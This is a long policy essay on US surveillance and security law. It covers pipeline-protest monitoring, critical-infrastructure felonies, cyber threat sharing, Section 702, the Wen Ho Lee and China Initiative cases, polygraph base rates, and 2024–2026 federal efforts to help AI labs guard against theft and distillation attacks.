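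The surveillance had limited success against the most serious sabotage. Between November 2016 and May 2017, two activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, burned construction equipment and used torches to damage pipeline valves. Neither had been charged when they publicly admitted this in July 2017. Reznicek was sentenced to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Their sabotage is evidence that the threat was real, but they were a tiny fraction of the people TigerSwan surveilled.

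TigerSwan mainly monitored opposition to a particular piece of property, whereas the Army's 1918 informants kept reporting on radicals after the war. Protecting that property seems to have been a real cause of the surveillance, not just an excuse for it. The company also had a financial reason to find more threats, and it later tried to sell its approach to other energy companies.

North Dakota's licensing board for private security provided most of the accountability. It sued TigerSwan in June 2017 for working without a license, and the company settled in 2020 for $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The board also obtained about 16,000 pages of documents through the lawsuit, and in 2022 the state's highest court rejected Energy Transfer's argument that they were not public records. Licensing law was not designed to control political surveillance, however, and the board acted only after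 most of the protesters had left.

### New felonies near infrastructure

State legislators responded to the pipeline protests with tougher penalties. By April 2024, 19 recent state laws had raised the penalties for protests on or near energy infrastructure or made such protests a felony, according to Type Investigations' *The War on Protest* (2024). The *US Protest Law Tracker* from ICNL, a civil liberties organization, lists 61 laws restricting protest of all kinds since 2017.

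In Arkansas, purposely entering posted or fenced pipeline property can bring six years in prison, according to ICNL. Florida allows up to five years for trespassing on posted infrastructure, compared with 60 days for most trespassing on private land. Montana's maximum is six months in jail. Some states also punish people or groups that help a trespasser, according to Lawfare.

Supporters argue that ordinary trespass laws do not reflect the full danger, because someone who tampers with a valve or a substation can hurt people miles away. This is a good reason to punish tampering more severely, but a weaker one for imprisoning someone for years for sitting down inside the fence.

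The penalties can also affect who comes under surveillance. Police usually need some suspicion of a crime to keep an intelligence file, and in some states a planned sit-in is now grounds to suspect a felony. If the law also covers conspiracy or assistance, investigators have a reason to look at the people who organize the sit-in, drive the protesters or pay for their food.

Legislators wrote most of these laws mainly for pipelines and power plants, and the laws' coverage of data centers is uneven. The West Virginia Legislature's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* lists 23 kinds of facilities and property, including stockyards, but does not name data centers. It also exempts free speech and assembly. FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 35. Criminal Law and Procedure § 35-46-10-1* ends its list with any facility that is "substantially similar" to the others, so a prosecutor could argue that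 a data center is similar to a telephone exchange. The Kansas Legislature's *Critical Infrastructure Facility Trespass* summarizes a 2025 change that added more telecommunications and broadband equipment to the state's law. This change may protect a data center's network connections without covering the whole building.

Two states widened their laws in 2026. Virginia made it a crime to intentionally damage information technology systems that public services, utilities or other critical infrastructure depend on, according to LegiList's *Damage or trespass to public services or utilities or critical infrastructure* (2026). Those systems could include a data center's servers, depending on whom they serve. Louisiana expanded its definition of critical infrastructure in May, but the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 188 (HB 1033)* (2026) describes the additions as "certain facilities,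 areas, equipment, and structures," which is too general to show whether data centers are included.

A protester at a data center can break one of these laws even if the law doesn't mention data centers, because many sites have their own substations, gas turbines and water equipment. West Virginia's law covers substations wherever they are, so climbing the fence around one beside a server hall is a different offense from walking into the hall's parking lot.

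The gap may soon close. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, writes model bills for states to adopt. ALEC's draft *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* names data centers. It would make unauthorized entry a felony if the person intended to steal, cause damage or observe security measures that are not public. The draft also includes protections for peaceful protest, journalism and labor activity, and it would require prosecutors to prove a specific intent to intimidate or coerce before treating an offense as terrorism. It is more careful than Arkansas's law, though a reporter who entered without authorization to document poor security might still face charges under it.

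### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Physical barriers do little against hackers, and the company they attack often sees the evidence first. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share that evidence. It lets them monitor their own networks for security purposes and share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or the government. A cyber threat indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as the internet address that controls a piece of malicious software. A defensive measure is a way to detect or block an attack. The act overrides other laws, including privacy laws, that might have prevented the sharing.

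The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes activity protected by the First Amendment, so a lab could not use the act to share a list of people calling for a boycott. It also excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service." A distillation attack might fall under this exclusion if the attacker only broke the rules for ordinary users. The exclusion is harder to apply to the campaigns that Anthropic described, which involved thousands of fraudulent accounts.

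Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. But this duty covers only information that the company knows at the time to be about a specific person. Suppose a lab shares technical details from 1,000 suspicious accounts, and 50 turn out to belong to innocent customers of the same reseller. If the lab did not know this when it shared the details, it probably did not break the rule.

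DHS passes the indicators to other agencies, including the FBI and the NSA. These agencies may use the indicators for cybersecurity. They may also use them to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to investigate hacking, identity fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden called the act a surveillance law because of these other uses. The permitted uses would not cover an investigation of a peaceful rally, although "serious economic harm" is somewhat open to interpretation.

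In return, companies that follow the rules are protected from lawsuits over their monitoring and sharing. To get that protection when they share with the government, they generally have to go through DHS. Participation is voluntary, and the act bars officials from using it to make a company share and from making a contract or grant depend on sharing. This is one of the few safeguards in infrastructure law aimed directly at government leverage, but it does not cover everything an agency could offer, and a company may still worry about annoying officials whose help it needs.

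The audits suggest that the main system's problem was declining use rather than the harm to privacy that critics feared. DHS's inspector general found in 2024 that participation in the department's automated sharing program had fallen from 304 organizations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93 percent. Joint reviews by the agencies' inspectors general have not reported serious harm to privacy, but they cover only the sharing that agencies know about and can examine. Companies also exchange a great deal of information privately.

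The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. The protection from lawsuits currently lasts until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

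### Section 702 and data centers

Section 702 lets the government compel a company to help, whereas sharing under the 2015 act is voluntary. The secret court that hears foreign intelligence cases approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. There were nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The government can also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets.

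The original law covered telephone companies, email services, businesses that store data for customers, and any other communication service provider with access to messages. One company refused to comply, and in 2022 the secret court ruled that the company did not fit the definition. An appeals court agreed in 2023 and left it to Congress to change the law. The published rulings conceal the company's type of business, but The New York Times reported that it was a data center.

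In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that "is being or may be used to transmit or store wire or electronic communications." To be covered, a company no longer has to provide communication services or have access to the messages. Congress excluded businesses that serve primarily as public accommodations (such as hotels), dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments. A data center fits none of these exclusions. The government can also direct its demands to a provider's employees, agents and, since 2024, custodians.

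The Justice Department argued that it needed the amendment because foreign targets' messages now passed through kinds of companies that Congress had not anticipated in 2008. The amendment did not change who could be a target, and the department promised to use the new category only for the type of company involved in the court case.

Critics such as Wyden answered that the law's wording covered far more businesses than that, including many that only maintain or house someone else's equipment. A promise by one attorney general does not bind the next, just as the limits that Stone set on the FBI in 1924 and Levi set in 1976 did not bind later attorneys general. Senator Mark Warner, who supported the renewal, acknowledged that the wording needed work and tried to narrow it later that year, but Congress left his fix out of the final bill.

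There was also the practical objection that the owner of a building full of servers may not be able to pick out one customer's messages, though an email company usually can. The owner might have to let the NSA connect to the equipment and trust the agency to take only what the law allows, much as RCA Global let the NSA choose from its telegrams. Encryption would reduce the risk if the owner didn't hold the keys.

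Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) recounts that lawmakers from both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' communications, and that Congress at first agreed only to a ten-day extension. After another temporary extension failed, the law lapsed in June, and Congress had not renewed it by early December.

The surveillance continued after the lapse because the court's yearly approval remains valid until it expires, and companies must comply until then (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Some lawmakers worried that companies might challenge their orders anyway. By July the urgency had faded, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), perhaps because so little had changed.

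Supporters have a strong case that the program is useful. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, and officials credit it with intercepting the email that led the FBI to Zazi. But the FBI has also searched the collected data for people arrested at protests and for thousands of donors to a congressional campaign. The secret court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread."

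Some of the largest searches were meant to protect infrastructure. In 2021 the FBI ran about 1.9 million search terms to find possible American victims of foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. Looking for victims is legitimate and can help a company find an intruder, but it also meant looking up a huge number of people and organizations that nobody suspected of anything in intelligence collected without warrants. The FBI later stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and required lawyers to approve large batches. By 2024 it counted fewer than 6,000 search terms about Americans in a year, though some of the drop came from changes in counting.

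An order under Section 702 is used to obtain information about foreign targets, and a data center's operator must help even if the site is perfectly secure. The order doesn't pay for guards, authorize background checks on technicians or prevent the theft of model weights. An AI lab that stores customers' messages may already fall under the older definition, so the 2024 change probably matters more for the companies that house its servers. The lab might never learn that one of those companies had received an order, because the government can require secrecy.

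The two activities could involve the same people. An engineer whom the government has cleared to receive secret warnings about hackers would also be a convenient person to carry out a secret order. Separating the roles would help the company tell whether an official was asking to defend its equipment or to collect data from it.

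## Screening scientists for espionage, 1999–2022

In 1995 the Central Intelligence Agency obtained a Chinese document with details of the W-88, an American nuclear warhead carried on submarines. A panel of weapons experts concluded that China had acquired some classified information about the design. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, looked for the source, and in May 1996 it gave the FBI a report that pointed to Wen Ho Lee. Lee was a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on weapons software at Los Alamos.

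### The case against Wen Ho Lee

There were good reasons to investigate Lee. He had access to information about the warhead, had traveled to China twice and had met Chinese nuclear scientists. But he and his wife were the only suspects the FBI pursued. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, part of a later Justice Department review by the Attorney General's Review Team, found that the Energy Department had misdescribed what the experts concluded. Its investigators had also excluded everyone at another laboratory because of one misunderstanding. An FBI manager who read the Energy Department's report in Albuquerque called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

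The FBI then neglected its only suspect. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, it could have searched Lee's work computer at any time from 1996 to 1998, but did not because of bad legal advice and poor communication. Lee also kept his access to secrets, at first because the FBI feared that removing it would alert him. In August 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Energy Department to stop keeping Lee in place for the investigation, but the department left him there until December 1998. In 1997, Lee copied more weapons files onto a portable tape. The Manhattan Project's security officers had handled their suspects at Berkeley better by removing them from the laboratory.

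In March 1999 Lee agreed to a search of his office, which led agents to the files he had copied. Two days later, FBI agents questioned him again and made threatening references to electrocution. The laboratory fired him the next day.

Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling information, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. They never charged him with espionage. Judge James Parker denied him bail after prosecutors argued that releasing him would endanger the country. Lee spent the following months in solitary confinement, apart from one hour a week with his family. Parker changed his mind about bail in August 2000, after the lead FBI agent admitted that some of his testimony had been wrong.

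On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defense information without authorization. His sentence was the 278 days he had already spent in jail. The US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Judge Parker considered the sentence fair but thought the conditions of Lee's detention had been "demeaning" and "unnecessarily punitive." He said the executive branch had led him astray and apologized to Lee. Parker was also puzzled that officials had called Lee too dangerous to release, then agreed to free him without significant restrictions shortly before they were due to give the judge a large volume of documents.

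Freeh defended the plea as the best way to find out what had happened to the tapes, since Lee had agreed to answer questions under oath. The copying was serious, whatever Lee's reason for it. The Congressional Research Service's report on the suspected theft, *China*, notes that the information was not classified at the time, but the review team counted it among the country's most prized nuclear secrets. Nobody has been charged with giving China the W-88 information.

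Lee's supporters believed that investigators had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese. The Energy Department's first plan, in June 1995, had proposed starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage" because China tried to recruit them. The review team found that investigators never did this. They listed people based on access, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and nine of the 20 people listed at the Livermore laboratory were born in the United States. The team concluded that the inquiry was careless but not racist.

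Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, swore that dozens of people with access and travel similar to Lee's had not been investigated. He believed that investigators had focused on Lee because he was ethnically Chinese. Vrooman also said that Chinese officials had approached visiting weapons scientists of every ethnicity. Ancestry could have mattered even if the investigators bore no ill will toward Chinese Americans. Scientists who had relatives in China or spoke fluent Chinese were more likely to travel there or host Chinese visitors, so even a neutrally compiled list of scientists with contacts in China would include a disproportionate number of Chinese Americans.

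### The polygraph program

The Energy Department also responded to the W-88 case by screening employees with polygraphs, or lie detectors. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to the relevant questions.

Lee's own polygraph tests should have made officials cautious. In December 1998 a contractor concluded that he had passed, but the FBI and the manager of the department's polygraph program later examined the results and disagreed.

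In March 1999 the Department of Energy began giving polygraph tests to about 800 people in its riskiest programs. That autumn Congress directed it to cover 13,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought 800 would be enough. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives a later estimate of more than 20,000. Scientists at the laboratories objected that nobody had shown the test could find spies, and the department asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence.

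The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), described a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if you picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar would have the more suspicious result 90 percent of the time. The council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than that.

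An examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The council considered a sensitive setting, which catches 80 percent of the spies, and a strict one, which avoids most false alarms. It also imagined using the same test on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

| People tested | Guilty people flagged | Guilty people missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
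|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, strict setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty, sensitive setting | 4,000 | 1,000 | About 800 | 83% |

The sensitive setting wrongly flags 16 percent of innocent people in both groups. Among the employees, it wrongly flags about 1,600 of the 9,990 innocent people and correctly flags eight spies. Among the criminal suspects, it wrongly flags 800 of the 5,000 innocent people and correctly flags 4,000 guilty ones. Someone who fails the test is therefore almost certainly innocent in the first group and probably guilty in the second, even though the test is equally accurate in both.

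Even a more accurate test could flag many more innocent employees than spies. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites studies with accuracy rates of 80 to 98 percent. If a test correctly classified 98 percent of both spies and innocent people, and 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 200 innocent employees. If a test caught eight of the spies, it could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 other employees, or fewer than one in a thousand, for half the flagged people to be spies.

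These calculations apply to any method of looking for rare offenders, including software that monitors for unusual behavior at an AI lab. The polygraph has the added problem that a trained spy may be able to control the reactions it measures.

### When a flag only triggers a second check

False alarms do less harm if a flag leads only to a quick second check. Suppose that check clears 95 percent of the innocent people and identifies seven of the eight spies. About 80 innocent people and seven spies would remain, so roughly one in 12 would be a spy. Investigating all of them thoroughly would then be practical.

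If the second check is an hour's look at someone's computer logs, one investigator could get through all 1,606 flagged employees in less than a year. If it is a month-long investigation of each person, the same job would take more than 130 years. A slow check therefore tempts an agency to set the first test to flag fewer people, which misses most of the spies. Even a quick check can't catch the two spies who passed the first test.

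The second check also has to be prone to different errors from the first. An anxious employee who fails a polygraph may seem just as anxious in an interview about it. Computer logs are better because they can show whether the employee copied secret files. Examining Lee's computer in 1996 would probably have been more useful than years of suspicion about his contacts.

A doctor follows a suspicious mammogram with a more accurate test, a biopsy. But the National Research Council found no test more accurate than the polygraph that could play the same role in screening for spies. Agencies had to rely on detailed investigations instead, and several seemed to limit the number of investigations by setting a strict threshold for flagging people. In one Defense Department program, only 290 of 8,784 people reacted strongly or disclosed something important. The Central Intelligence Agency at one point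 left several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some could not do their normal work for years.

The council also found a widespread belief among officials that passing a polygraph cleared someone of suspicion, though under a strict setting most spies would pass too. Security officials replied that the polygraph was better than background checks at revealing disqualifying conduct. The council accepted that fear of the test could deter some wrongdoing and prompt confessions, but concluded that agencies should not rely on the test to screen employees.

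In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause. It expected to test about 2,000 to 2,500 people instead of more than 20,000. It kept some random tests and still tested people assigned to work for which another agency required a polygraph.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, to coordinate its response to Chinese espionage, theft of trade secrets and other threats. It also pursued academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for American research grants. Prosecutors argued that agencies needed this information to judge conflicts of interest. But an undisclosed job is much easier to detect than the theft of a secret, and it is weak evidence that a theft occurred.

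AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* reports that MIT Technology Review had counted at least 150 defendants in 77 China Initiative cases by December 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases had led to convictions, but most were still pending. The magazine had to assemble much of its list from court records because the Justice Department had never defined what counted as a China Initiative case.

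Conviction rates are a better test of discrimination than the share of defendants who are of Chinese heritage. That share could be high even without discrimination, because the initiative was about China and the Chinese government recruits heavily among people with ties to the country. But if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, they should lose more of those cases. *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021) describes a Committee of 100 study of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. The committee, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. This fits the claim that prosecutors applied a lower standard to them, though some defendants may also have avoided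 conviction because they were in China.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to go on trial under the initiative. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a part-time position at a Chinese university while he worked on NASA grants, but did not charge him with passing on secrets. FBI agents had watched Hu and his son for nearly two years, and an agent admitted at the trial to using false information in the investigation. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* also mentions criticism of the agents for seizing documents without a warrant. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the judge acquitted Hu that September.

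Gang Chen, a nanoengineering professor at MIT, faced similar accusations about grants from the Energy Department. In January 2022, a year after his arrest, the Justice Department concluded that it could not prove its case, and a judge dismissed all the charges (Thomas, 2022). Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the application rules did not require Chen to disclose the ties in question, which the prosecutors could have checked with them before his arrest.

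Other cases had mixed results. In September 2022 a judge threw out the fraud convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, because prosecutors had not shown that he schemed to deprive anyone of money or property. The judge let one conviction for making a false statement stand, but an appeals court overturned it in 2024. Thomas (2022), in *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down*, notes that two other academics also received milder outcomes in the week of the September ruling, though both were still punished.

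Researchers could also come under investigation without facing criminal charges. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran its own reviews of undisclosed foreign ties. Most of the affected scientists identified as Asian, according to NIH, and new cases peaked in 2019.

Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022 after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the department's motives but said that grouping the cases together had created a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. He warned that losing the trust of Chinese Americans would make the country less safe, since China's government also tried to intimidate them. His division would supervise academic cases and consider whether a researcher who left out information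 had meant to deceive, whether the omission was important and whether it affected national or economic security. It would also consider civil or administrative penalties, and scientists who corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution.

### Fear among scientists

Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Harvard analyzed a December 2021 to March 2022 survey of about 1,300 professors of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers warned that the United States would lose talent to China and other countries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*.

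The survey probably overstates how many people left or would leave, because professors who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never go. It also took place during the pandemic, when anti-Asian violence was rising, and there was no matching survey from before 2018, so it cannot isolate the effect of the prosecutions. Still, about nine in ten respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, which makes it harder to dismiss them as people who had already decided to leave.

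An AI lab could lose talent in the same way. If screening makes it harder to recruit the people who invent new training methods, the lab may protect its existing methods but fail to develop better ones. A departing researcher may also take expertise to a competitor without stealing any files.

### The thefts were real

Defenders of strict enforcement argue that these costs must be weighed against real losses. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a large Chinese effort to acquire American technology through hacking, insiders and supposed research partnerships. Several insiders were convicted during the initiative. In April 2021 a jury found that Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, had stolen formulas for can coatings to start a company in China with government support. In 2022 another jury convicted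 Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, of conspiring to steal turbine technology to benefit China.

The strongest case was against Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu recruited experts from aviation companies by inviting them to China to give talks. In 2017 one of his recruits, an engineer at GE Aviation, gave a presentation in Nanjing. The FBI and the company learned of the contact, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu began asking for technical files and arranged to meet the engineer in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

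GE Aviation had technology worth stealing and needed the government's help to stop Xu, a foreign intelligence officer. The FBI had a specific contact to follow and a witness who could show what Xu wanted. In the cases against Hu and Chen, investigators started with the men's ties to China and never established that either had stolen anything.

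## Government help in securing AI labs, 2024–2026

AI labs face the same limits as GE Aviation. They can see suspicious logins and downloads before any agency does, but they can do little about the foreign intelligence service that may be responsible. American officials were investigating a theft at one of these companies in 2024, and by mid-2026 they were offering to help prevent further thefts.

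### Evidence that AI labs are targets

In 2024 RAND published a study of how thieves could steal model weights. It identified 38 kinds of attack and advised labs to keep the weights on a few closely controlled systems and give fewer employees access. The study also introduced the five security levels that RAND later applied to training methods. Stopping the most capable states would require more secure data centers and hardware, and *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the necessary research as underdeveloped.

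There was less evidence of actual attacks than of the potential ones the RAND study described. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The company did not tell the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to check.

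The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. In May 2022 Ding began copying confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. He pasted it into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. In June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by 2023 he was running his own company in China. While Ding was abroad, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

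Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the copying began. He told an investigator he had only wanted a record of his own work. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company, and reviewed his earlier activity. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

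A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since Ding's work for Chinese companies began three years later. Closer monitoring of file transfers might have caught him much earlier. His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but the argument suggests another remedy, letting fewer people open such documents. Neither measure requires collecting information on anyone's politics or ancestry. The FBI acted after Ding had taken the files, which supports Arnold's complaint that arresting a spy after the theft is too late.

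The government has also become concerned about distillation attacks. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of such attacks in February 2026. In April the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models and directed agencies to work with companies on information sharing and countermeasures. Much of the public evidence comes from the labs, which have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals. An outsider could check their claims only by examining customers' records, which would create a privacy problem.

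The attacks on data centers abroad are easier to verify. Besides the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Persian Gulf, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentions Ukrainian drone strikes on Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, which disrupted internet services. These attacks show that governments at war now consider data centers worth hitting, but because they happened during wars, they are weak evidence that drones will attack data centers in the United States.

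Model theft has also become more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a preview of its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A year earlier, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI models had been finding them in single or double digits. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would get a hacking tool as well as a commercial product.

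Labs need more government help with some of these threats than with others. No lab can run its own air defense. Against state hackers, agencies can share what they know about the same group's other attacks. But in cases like Ding's, and in most distillation attacks, the company holds nearly all the evidence. An agency may know who is behind a suspicious account or a foreign job offer, but the lab has to notice the account or the downloads first.

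### The June 2026 directives

President Trump signed two directives on AI security within four days. The second, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), is a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, including contract terms for their suppliers. The offer to protect AI labs is in section 4(c), a single paragraph.

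Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
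- "assisting with personnel vetting"
- security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The NSA already offers defense contractors free services such as blocking connections to malicious internet addresses and scanning their networks for weak points. Extending these services to an AI lab would require very little information about its employees.

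The word "willing" means that a lab can decline, and "may include" means that agencies need not offer everything on the list. The memorandum leaves vetting assistance almost undefined. An agency could advise a lab on designing its own background checks, or it could look up the lab's applicants in intelligence files. Section 4(c) does not specify which records officials may consult, how long they may keep the names or whether a rejected applicant can respond. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 specified who would investigate and what they should look for.

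If a lab sends an agency the names of thirty applicants and an official replies that one of them is a concern, the lab may quietly hire someone else. The rejected applicant might never hear about the warning, and would have trouble identifying a government decision to challenge, since the lab made the choice. William Greene could sue in the 1950s because the Navy itself had taken away his access to secrets. An engineer with a formal clearance could also be better off than the applicant, because the clearance system has published standards and appeals. Still, if the agency knew that the applicant worked for a foreign intelligence service, it would be irresponsible not to warn the lab.

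The memorandum also went to the FBI and DHS, but section 4(c) gives neither a role. The FBI is the main agency for catching spies inside the United States, so it would presumably join once a partnership identified a suspect. Until then, the labs' partners would be the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 bars the national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," and it makes their leaders responsible for compliance. The restriction applies to what the agencies do with AI, so it does not cover what they may collect about the people who build it. It also prohibits only surveillance that another rule already forbids or that nobody has authorized. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an engineer could not sue an agency for violating section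 2(d) itself.

Trump signed the earlier directive, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It is mostly about protecting other people's computers from advanced models. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."

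Section 3(b) sets out a voluntary arrangement. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days precede this limited release, not necessarily the public one. Access must come with suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider risks. Protection against insider risks is important because each additional government tester with access to an unreleased model could leak or steal something.

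Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a supporting law, and the order does not invoke one. The clause therefore prevents officials from claiming that the order gave them a licensing power, but it does not stop them from pressing a company to cooperate or relying on another law. Like NSPM-11, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a lab could not sue simply because its participation no longer felt voluntary.

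The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies defend their networks, to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry. Its members would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the repairs. Sharing this information poses little danger to privacy, since a report about a software flaw need not identify anyone.

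### What agencies have carried out

Pre-release model testing has moved fastest, partly because it had already begun. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary and focused on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In the week of the executive order, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

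Some later measures looked less voluntary. In June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed later that month that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration.

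The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it. Officials planned to give the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covers and who can see it.

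The framework reportedly exempts American models whose weights anyone can download (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The order is mainly meant to address what a model could help hackers do, and hackers can use a downloadable model from the day it is released. The exemption would make sense if the aim were to prevent theft, because the weights are already free.

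Critics from different political camps have objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not know the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The government has a reasonable case for hiding the tests, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help hackers or let a lab tune its model to avoid the threshold. It has a much weaker case for hiding the rules on what officials may do with the information companies give them.

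The public has also lost a source of information about the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

The White House launched a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate the use of AI in finding cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. By November it also had an AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA, the agency that knows them best.

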